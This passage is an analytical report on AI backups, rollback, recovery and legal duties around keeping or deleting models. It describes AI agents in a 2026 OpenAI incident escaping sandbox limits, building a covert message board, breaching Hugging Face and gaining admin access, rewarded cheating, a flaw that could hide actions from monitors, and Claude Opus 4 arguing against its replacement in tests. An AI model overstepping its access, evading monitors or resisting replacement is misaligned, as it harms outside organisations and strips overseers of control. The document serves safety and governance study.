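An agent restored from backup can make the same payment twice, even if the restore works perfectly and the agent follows its instructions at every step. New weights wouldn't prevent the second payment unless the model happened to check with the bank first. Wu and colleagues produced a double payment in much the same way with an agent built on LangGraph.

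If the program instead records the payment as complete before the agent sends it, a crash between the two steps leaves a record of a payment the supplier never received. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows, each in a version that acts first and a version that records first, and interrupted every one between the two steps. Acting first led to a repeated or missing action in 90 cases, and recording first did so in 93. Because they interrupted every workflow at the worst possible moment, the results show that neither order is safe, but not how often real agents pay twice.

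The usual solution is to give the payment a unique identifier, called an idempotency key. The program creates the key and saves it in the 9:00 checkpoint, and the agent sends it with the payment at 9:01. When the restored agent sends the same key at 9:11, the bank recognises it and returns the original receipt without paying again. If the program created the key only at 9:01, the restored agent would create a new one and the bank would treat the request as a second payment. The bank must also store the key long enough. If it discards keys after a day, an agent restored a week later could still pay twice.

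When a service doesn't accept such keys, the restored agent should search the bank's records for the invoice number before paying, and stop and ask a person if it can't tell whether the invoice was paid. Zhang and Liu's recovery system, described earlier, had a similar rule for unresolved outside actions.

### Asking an agent to repair the damage

A developer might hope to restore a sound model and have it repair the faulty one's errors. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested how well AI agents do this. The study used 129 saved states from simulated tasks, such as customer service for a phone company. Each state was saved just after an AI agent made a real error, such as enabling roaming on the wrong line. Twelve models continued from these states with four levels of help, making 5,760 attempts in total.

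For a complete recovery, the agent had to correct the error, leave protected data intact and finish the task. In the customer service tasks, it also had to tell the user about the error. The table shows the share of attempts that corrected the error and the share that recovered completely.

| Help given | Corrected, all models | Recovered, all models | Corrected, GPT-6.1-sol | Recovered, GPT-6.1-sol |
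|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| The location of the error | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| Instructions for repairing it | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, did best, though it attempted only 75 of the 129 states. Scores were low partly because some errors were impossible to fix. Dokme and colleagues demonstrated fixes for 57 errors, proved that 15 had none, and couldn't determine whether the other 57 were fixable. Even on fixable errors in the two groups of tasks that every model attempted, the best model recovered completely only 54% of the time when given instructions.

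They also examined 30 sequences of actions step by step to see when an error became impossible to repair. In the nine where they could identify the exact moment, it was the erroneous action itself, so quicker detection would not have helped.

Damage can go unnoticed when an agent completes its task without repairing it. In one group of tasks, 40 of the 84 successful attempts left the original error in place, and some of these left a duplicate payment. In another group, agents corrected the error with the help of instructions in 84 attempts, but later reversed the correction in 13 of them.

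Most attempts started from another model's error, as an older model does when it takes over open tasks after a rollback. The simulated errors don't show how often a real service would have this problem, but they are a good reason not to hand over the open tasks automatically. The developer should first use the action logs to list what needs repair, then give the agent specific instructions and check the affected accounts directly.

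### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI restored a damaged service but restarted the model that had damaged it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was training several research models it never meant to release. Many of the training tasks gave agents no internet access and no way to contact one another. The agents got around both restrictions. Starting on 12 May, they used a shared service that supplied software packages as an unauthorised message board.

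By 4 July, the agents' activity had caused an outage in the service. OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also cleared the agents' message board. The company then restarted its cybersecurity evaluations with the same model. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board. Over the following days they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also got into four other unnamed services.

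The message board was a form of agent state that stored the agents' discoveries outside the weights. Clearing it removed those discoveries but not the model's tendency to look for ways to communicate. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model and found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common as training went on. Complex cheating, which the training rewarded, had also increased. A model with these habits could build another message board given the opportunity.

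The weights were only one cause of the attack. The evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack, which suggests that agents turned to the board when they were stuck. OpenAI also ran the evaluation without many of the safeguards it uses in its products. A later test found that adding ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely. OpenAI might therefore have prevented a repeat without changing the weights, but rebuilding the package service changed neither the tasks nor the safeguards.

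Poor communication within the company made the wrong repair more likely. In late May, one team had noticed an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the outage in July didn't know how significant this was, so they treated the problem mainly as a weakness in a shared service. Before restarting the evaluations, they needed to know why the agents had overloaded it.

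### Quarantine, pauses and resumption

On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. It then quarantined the main model responsible, keeping the weights but barring ordinary use. According to a 28 July update in OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026), the company deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. Quarantine preserves the evidence but doesn't repair the model, so the faults will return if anyone puts the weights back into use.

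OpenAI also engaged Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, to investigate the models' behaviour independently. They published their own report on 26 August. An outside review was particularly useful here because OpenAI had already misjudged the problem once.

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it looked for more evidence that its models were aligned. OpenAI also required monitoring of all reinforcement learning with tools for its more capable models. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false alarm.

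Another agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web but sent questions to a public chatbot. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

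OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and carried out further security tests. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes a statement that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it. The company had used teams of AI agents to test its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped from isolated environments, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with one another. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training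 environment*, published on 23 October, describes new offline environments for training.

Outside confirmation of OpenAI's repairs is limited. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

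The conditions for ending the September pause concerned containment. Meeting them made it harder for a model to escape but didn't show that the models had stopped trying. This time, OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved, even though the reward signal had already penalised this behaviour correctly. Because the signal was correct, OpenAI had no obvious error to remove before retraining from an earlier checkpoint.

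### Effects beyond the developer's reach

Some of the July damage was outside OpenAI's systems. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The host can delete the dataset but not the copies other people may have downloaded. Stolen credentials are easier to deal with because their owner can cancel and replace them.

Once an agent has published information, even harmless information, it can be impossible to take back. Condon describes OpenAI agents that found freely available information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Restoring OpenAI's models would not help those organisations, which may have to check and repair their own systems.

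Losing control of a model's weights is the hardest loss to reverse. If the Allen Institute found a dangerous fault in Olmo 3, it could publish a corrected version, but people could go on running, modifying and sharing the old one. Stolen weights are just as hard to recover. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Having its own copy did not help Meta limit the spread of the others. A developer should therefore treat an open release as permanent and test beforehand for faults that it might otherwise expect to fix later.

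Harm to people may also outlast the model that caused it. Rolling back GPT-4o stopped the flattering version from giving new advice, but it didn't warn the user who said they had stopped taking a medicine with ChatGPT's support. To help such users, a developer has to find out who received bad advice, warn them and correct it. Injuries may still be permanent, though the developer may be able to repay financial losses.

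### Do backups make AI failures recoverable?

Backups support an optimistic argument about AI safety. Engineers have made most technologies safer by trying them and fixing the faults that appeared. If developers can stop a bad model and restore an earlier one, they can improve AI the same way, and with each failure they lose some time and money but can try again.

The argument holds only if people notice the failure in time, have a copy from before it, still control the computers needed to run that copy, and can bear the harm already done. The GPT-4o rollback met all four conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI noticed the wrong problem first and the agents did much more damage, but staff were still able to shut them down.

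Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers must align a dangerously capable system correctly on the first critical attempt, because a misaligned one would kill everyone and leave nobody to try again. His argument isn't specifically about backups, but it applies to them. The weights of an earlier, safer model might survive on a disk with nobody left to load them. Separate credentials could keep an AI agent from deleting the backup, but they wouldn't protect the people who know how to restore it.

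Yudkowsky also doubts that failures in weaker systems will prepare developers for this attempt. Methods that work on a weak model may stop working on a much more capable one, and a model that understands its situation may behave well until it is strong enough to win. His conclusion assumes that a system can become capable enough to defeat all human resistance, that its goals will be badly wrong, and that developers won't discover this while they can still stop it. If any of these assumptions is false, a restore may still be possible.

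In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees that there may be no second chance after a critical failure, but he thinks developers can learn a lot from experiments and smaller failures before then. On this view, saved models are valuable even if they could never reverse a catastrophe. For example, researchers could use OpenAI's quarantined model to study how agents learn to cooperate without permission and to test ways of preventing it. This argument depends on failures in weaker models resembling those in stronger ones, and on companies acting on what they learn. The evidence from OpenAI is mixed, since agents escaped their restrictions again in September, but the company then stopped training the model involved.

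A second reply draws on *AI Control* (2023), in which Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research study safeguards meant to work even if a model is deliberately trying to defeat them. Good safeguards would let developers survive failures by more capable models, so backups would stay useful for longer. This assumes that the safeguards keep working as models become more capable. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the monitoring wasn't running on those evaluations. The weakness that METR and Redwood found could also have hidden many actions from the monitoring.

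The July incident doesn't settle the disagreement. OpenAI describes agents that were trying to pass an evaluation, and mentions no attempt by them to avoid being shut down. The incident is good evidence that developers can recover from agents that exceed their permissions, but weak evidence that they could recover from a more capable model that resists shutdown.

Like clean test samples, a long record of successful recoveries can't rule out a rare failure. The risk of a failure that nobody can reverse may rise as models become more capable.

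A tested backup is a real safeguard if a developer's staff could still stop a new model and restore another when the new one tried to prevent them. The developer should ask whether they could before running the new model, because otherwise having a backup is no reason to run it.

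## Who may restore a model, and what law requires to be kept or deleted

A developer with a sound backup can still lose hours if nobody knows who may use it, as in OpenAI's slow shutdown of a training run in September 2026, described earlier. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as admitting that the failure of the automatic stop led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Settling in advance who may make each decision can prevent such confusion. The law also limits the choices, because some rules require a developer to correct a faulty system or preserve evidence, while others require it to delete a model.

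### Decision rights

Stopping a model should require less authority than starting one, because a mistaken stop interrupts the service for a while, whereas a harmful model continues to do harm while an engineer waits for permission to stop it. The division of authority below is a proposal.

| Decision | Who may make it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a model or training run | Any on-call engineer or an automated monitor | Incident lead reviews it within an hour |
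| Roll back to a pre-approved release | Incident lead | Safety lead reviews it within a day |
| Roll back to any other version | Incident lead and safety lead together | Acceptance tests come first |
| Retrain from an earlier checkpoint | Head of research | Someone outside the training team approves the restore point |
| Load a quarantined model to investigate it | Safety lead and security lead together | Isolated machine and a fixed end date |
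| Return a quarantined model to service | Chief executive, with written advice from the safety lead | Board's safety committee can refuse |
| Delete a permanent copy | Two people from different teams | Lawyers confirm that no duty to keep it applies |

A fast rollback depends on the list of pre-approved releases. Without that list, the incident lead would have to judge during the incident whether an old model is safe. The safety lead should update the list after every release and remove any model that fails a restore test or has a weakness that current safeguards don't cover.

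Any investigator should be able to pause automatic deletion. An automated monitor can be allowed to stop a model, but AI systems shouldn't approve restores or deletions, because that would undo the separation between agents and the backup store.

The developer should record who made each decision, when and why, the hashes of the versions involved, and the evidence available at the time. Recording the times of the alert, the decision and the action separately shows whether people or machines caused a delay.

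### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks cover

Both companies' published frameworks explain who approves a new model but give much less detail about bringing back an old one. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on each deployment. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, advises on the decision, and the board can reverse it. The group can also fast-track its review of an urgent risk while its chair arranges an immediate response with company leadership. The appendix that sets out these powers doesn't assign anyone to order a rollback, release a quarantined model or delete one.

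The framework also covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The flattering version of GPT-4o would fall well below that threshold. The 2025 edition gave safety drills a lower priority than continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards. Red-teaming can find weaknesses, but it doesn't give staff practice making emergency decisions.

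OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, lists approval by several people and detailed logging among the controls on access to unreleased weights. It includes no rules on rollbacks, backups or the deletion of copies, though the separate incident response plan it refers to may contain them.

OpenAI has been changing its procedures since the Hugging Face attack. In August 2026 it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By November, a model needed one safety review to move from research to internal use and another before public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model released before these changes may not have met the new standards, so rolling back to it could return a less thoroughly reviewed model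 to service.

OpenAI has also built a system called Control Room to stop research jobs (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). Each job has an identifier, and the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue before producing more output. After an automated monitor orders a stop, the model can keep producing output for at most 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all requests are denied. OpenAI says it already had other systems for taking down public models. Control Room removes much of the delay in carrying out a stop, but someone still has to decide what to restore.

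According to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, a committee of OpenAI's board can halt unsafe releases. Kolter, who chairs the committee, declined to say whether it had ever done so. It is unclear whether returning an old or quarantined model to service would count as a release.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, make the final decisions about development and deployment. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires them to report these decisions to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Both bodies must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. The policy's governance section doesn't assign responsibility for rollbacks, restores or deletions.

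Anthropic intends to collect logs of all critical AI development activities and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. If these logs cover the backup store, they could show who restored or deleted a model. Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance with the policy about once a year, but the policy contains no restore procedure, so reviewers can't check compliance with one.

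### European duties to correct a faulty system

Two articles of the EU's AI Act deal directly with recovery, but they apply only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The first, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers "may" achieve this through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans", so they can comply without keeping a backup.

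According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider with reason to believe that its system breaks the EU AI Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also inform distributors and, where relevant, the organisations using the system. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and notify the authorities.

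Rolling back could satisfy this duty if the earlier version complied with the Act. A provider with no backup could comply by disabling the system, but its customers would lose the service.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI used in regulated products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

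A company that sells a recruitment tool built on Claude or GPT would usually be the provider with these duties, even though it has no copy of the model. It can change its own software, but it can return to an earlier model only while the developer still offers it. Anthropic promises in *Model deprecations* to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. For example, Anthropic announced on 23 November 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027. A provider whose fallback is an old model has until the retirement date to test another.

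Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act. They can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. If a model's risks become unacceptable, signatories must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling it. They must also report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days. The Act itself has allowed the Commission to order a general-purpose model's withdrawal or recall since August 2026.

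Retraining can create reporting duties too. OpenAI's governance framework provides for an updated risk report if further post-training materially changes a model's abilities. A developer that retrains a model to remove a fault should check whether its old report still applies.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they respond to critical safety incidents and protect unreleased weights. They must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer may not have to report a stolen backup under this law. New York's RAISE Act,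 which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

Neither law requires a developer to keep a tested backup or to be able to restore an earlier model. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but it wouldn't have required them to restore one.

Most legal retention requirements apply to documents. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation for ten years after putting a system on the market, and automatic logs for at least six months. A provider could meet these requirements without keeping a working copy of the model.

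### The right to make copies

Copyright law matters most to customers who run someone else's model on their own machines, such as a hospital that wants to back up a licensed diagnostic model in case its servers fail. Section 117 of the US Copyright Act allows the owner of a copy of a computer program to make another for archival purposes, but the owner must destroy that archival copy if they lose the right to keep the program. A separate provision permits the copy that a computer makes when someone switches it on for repair. The repairer can't use that copy for anything else and must destroy it as soon as the repair is finished.

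Article 5 of the EU's Software Directive gives lawful users of a program the right to make a backup if they need one to use it, and a contract can't take that right away. The article also lets them copy the program to correct errors, unless the contract provides otherwise. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a user couldn't resell a backup copy without the copyright holder's permission, even if the original disc was damaged or lost.

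None of these provisions clearly covers weights. US law defines a computer program as statements or instructions that a computer uses to bring about a result. Weights could count as part of the program because they largely determine what an AI system does. But they are numbers that the serving code reads, and that code contains the conventional instructions, so the weights look more like data. They may have no copyright protection, because a training program computed them and US copyright requires a human author. The hospital then wouldn't need section 117 to copy them, although its contract or trade-secret law could still forbid copying.

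Section 117's right to make archival copies belongs only to those who own their copy of the software, and US courts often treat customers as licensees who don't. The safest solution is a contract that specifies how many backups the customer may make, where it may store them, and whether it may run them for restore tests.

Licences for published models vary. Olmo 3's licence lets anyone copy the model and keep it. Meta's licence for Llama 3 requires users to delete the model, which would include any backups, if Meta terminates their licence for a breach.

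Copyright may limit developers' right to copy their own models' weights. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The same month, London's High Court held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image model, were not an infringing copy because they didn't store the images used in training. If other courts follow the Munich ruling, each backup of a model could count as another copy of the works it has memorised.

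### Escrow for customers

A right to make backups doesn't help a customer who never receives the files. Under software escrow, an independent agent holds the supplier's source code and releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. For an AI system, the deposit should also include the weights, the software and records saved with them, and instructions for running the model. The agreement must give the customer permission to use the deposited material, because having the files doesn't automatically give them that right.

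If a bankrupt supplier's estate rejects a licence, section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code generally lets the customer keep its existing rights to the intellectual property, including rights under a related escrow agreement. It doesn't require the estate to keep maintaining or updating the model.

An escrow deposit is a backup, so the escrow agent should test that the model can be run from it and repeat the test after each update. The customer also needs suitable hardware, so escrow is more practical for small specialised models than for the largest ones.

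A company may refuse to deposit valuable secret weights in escrow because they could be stolen. Encryption protects the weights only until the customer needs to run the model. Customers who can't get an escrow agreement can test a model from a second supplier and keep their own prompts and data in a form that works with both models.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to destroy models as well as the data used to develop them. In 2021, it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app accused of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping photos from deactivated accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and face data in question, along with any models or algorithms developed with them. The FTC imposed similar terms on the weight-loss company WW in 2022, over children's data, and on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, over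 facial recognition.

These cases involved narrower systems than today's leading language models, which no US regulator appears to have ordered destroyed. Private lawsuits could also lead to a model's destruction. US copyright law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies, and The New York Times has asked for this remedy against OpenAI's models.

A duty to delete data may leave the weights intact but make retraining harder. In a 2025 settlement with authors, Anthropic agreed to destroy pirated book files it had downloaded, but not its models. A developer that loses data its model was trained on can still roll back to a saved version of the model, but it can't repeat the original training exactly.

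Litigation can also create a duty to keep material. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversation logs it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. A developer facing both a deletion order and a lawsuit about the same model should ask the court or regulator how to proceed before destroying anything.

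### How a deletion order reaches the archive

Suppose a developer has trained the one-trillion-weight model described earlier, with 60 days of base training, six stages and four releases. Six months after the last release, a regulator finds that the developer had no right to use one collection of photos. The regulator orders the developer to delete the photos and every model "developed in whole or in part" with them. The data manifest shows that training first used the photos on day 20, during the first stage, which lasted until day 50.

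The crash-recovery and daily copies have expired, so the archive holds 18 checkpoints. The order reaches 16 of them.

| Kind of copy | In the archive | Trained on the photos | Storage to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly training states | 8 | 6 | 84 TB |
| End of each stage | 6 | 6 | 84 TB |
| Releases | 4 | 4 | 8 TB |
| Total | 18 | 16 | 176 TB |

Only the weekly checkpoints from days 7 and 14 predate the photos. The developer can restart from day 14 without the photos, repeating 46 days of base training and all the post-training. If the order had come more than a year after the release, the weekly copies would have expired and the developer would have had to start from the beginning.

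If, before training, the developer built the tokenizer from a sample that included captions from the photo collection, the regulator might consider the tokenizer partly developed with that data. Every checkpoint uses the tokenizer, so the developer might also have to delete the day-14 copy. The developer should settle this with the regulator before spending money on retraining.

Besides the main archive, the developer must search second copies at other sites, offline drives, escrow deposits, quarantined versions and researchers' laptops. For files under a write-once lock, the developer should check that the regulator will accept destroying the encryption keys instead of deleting the files. A smaller model trained on the released model's answers might also count as developed "in part" with the photos, even if it was never trained on them directly.

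The order leaves the developer no release of this model to restore. To keep its service running, the developer needs an older model built without the photos. It should also record the hashes of the deleted files and who deleted them, because this record can help prove compliance but can't be used to rebuild the weights.

### Erasing personal data from backups

People in the EU and UK can ask an organisation to erase their personal data, although the right has exceptions. Backups complicate this because an organisation may be unable to remove one person's data without rewriting the whole copy. The UK's data protection regulator accepts in its guidance that data may stay in a backup until it is overwritten on the normal schedule, provided the organisation puts the data "beyond use" in the meantime and explains this to the person.

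Restoring a backup made before data was erased can bring that data back. Suppose a user deletes an AI assistant's memory of their medical history on 3 March, and on 10 March the developer restores the memory system from a copy made on 1 March. The assistant has the history again and may mention it in the next conversation. The developer therefore needs a separate list of erasure requests and, before the restored system goes into service, must apply those made since the backup. The list can identify users by account number so that it doesn't repeat the erased information.

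Personal data is harder to delete from a model's weights because a developer can't look up one person's data there and remove it. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from the model or obtaining it through prompts is insignificant. Hamburg's regulator had argued earlier that year that language models don't store personal data at all. On the Board's view, an archived model may contain personal data and need a legal basis for storage. The Board also said regulators could order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data.

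The EU's data protection law may change. According to White & Case, the European Commission has proposed amendments, which are still under negotiation.

### Anthropic's promise to keep its weights

A commitment to preserve models can conflict with these duties to delete them. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of released models, and of all models in significant internal use from November 2025 onwards, for at least the company's lifetime. The promise doesn't cover every checkpoint or unsuccessful experiment. The announcement includes no exception for deletion orders, but a company must still obey the law despite a voluntary promise.

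Anthropic gives four reasons for the commitment. Some users value particular older models, and researchers can learn from comparing them with newer ones. The third reason is safety. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, especially by a model with different values. It preferred ethical methods but sometimes misbehaved when it had no other option. Anthropic hopes that handling retirement in a way models find less concerning will reduce such behaviour. The last reason, which the company calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

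Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records any preferences, without promising to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then introduced both.

A company can keep a model's weights without keeping the model available. Anthropic says the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to their number, and requests to most retired models now fail. Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it kept available after retirement to paying users of its chat service and, on request, through the API. It also gave Opus 3 a newsletter, which staff review but don't edit, in response to the model's request for somewhere to share its reflections. Anthropic hasn't promised to do the same for other models.

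The programmer Simon Willison supports archiving weights but rejects the idea that Claude Opus 3 has morally relevant preferences about retirement. Preservation benefits users and researchers whether or not he is right. The safety argument for it also holds if models have no experiences, as long as their expectations about replacement affect their behaviour.

Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights is weakest if the company fails. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomes the promise but points out that it ends with the company. He suggests that Anthropic arrange for others to take over the weights until it is safe to release them. In a bankruptcy, the weights could be among the company's most valuable assets, and a buyer might have no reason to keep old models that earn nothing.

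An agreement similar to escrow could fill this gap. Anthropic could choose a successor, pay for storage, and specify who may run the models and for what purpose. The successor would need the weights, the serving software, the decryption keys, and security strong enough to prevent theft. It would also need authority to delete a model if a court ordered it to.
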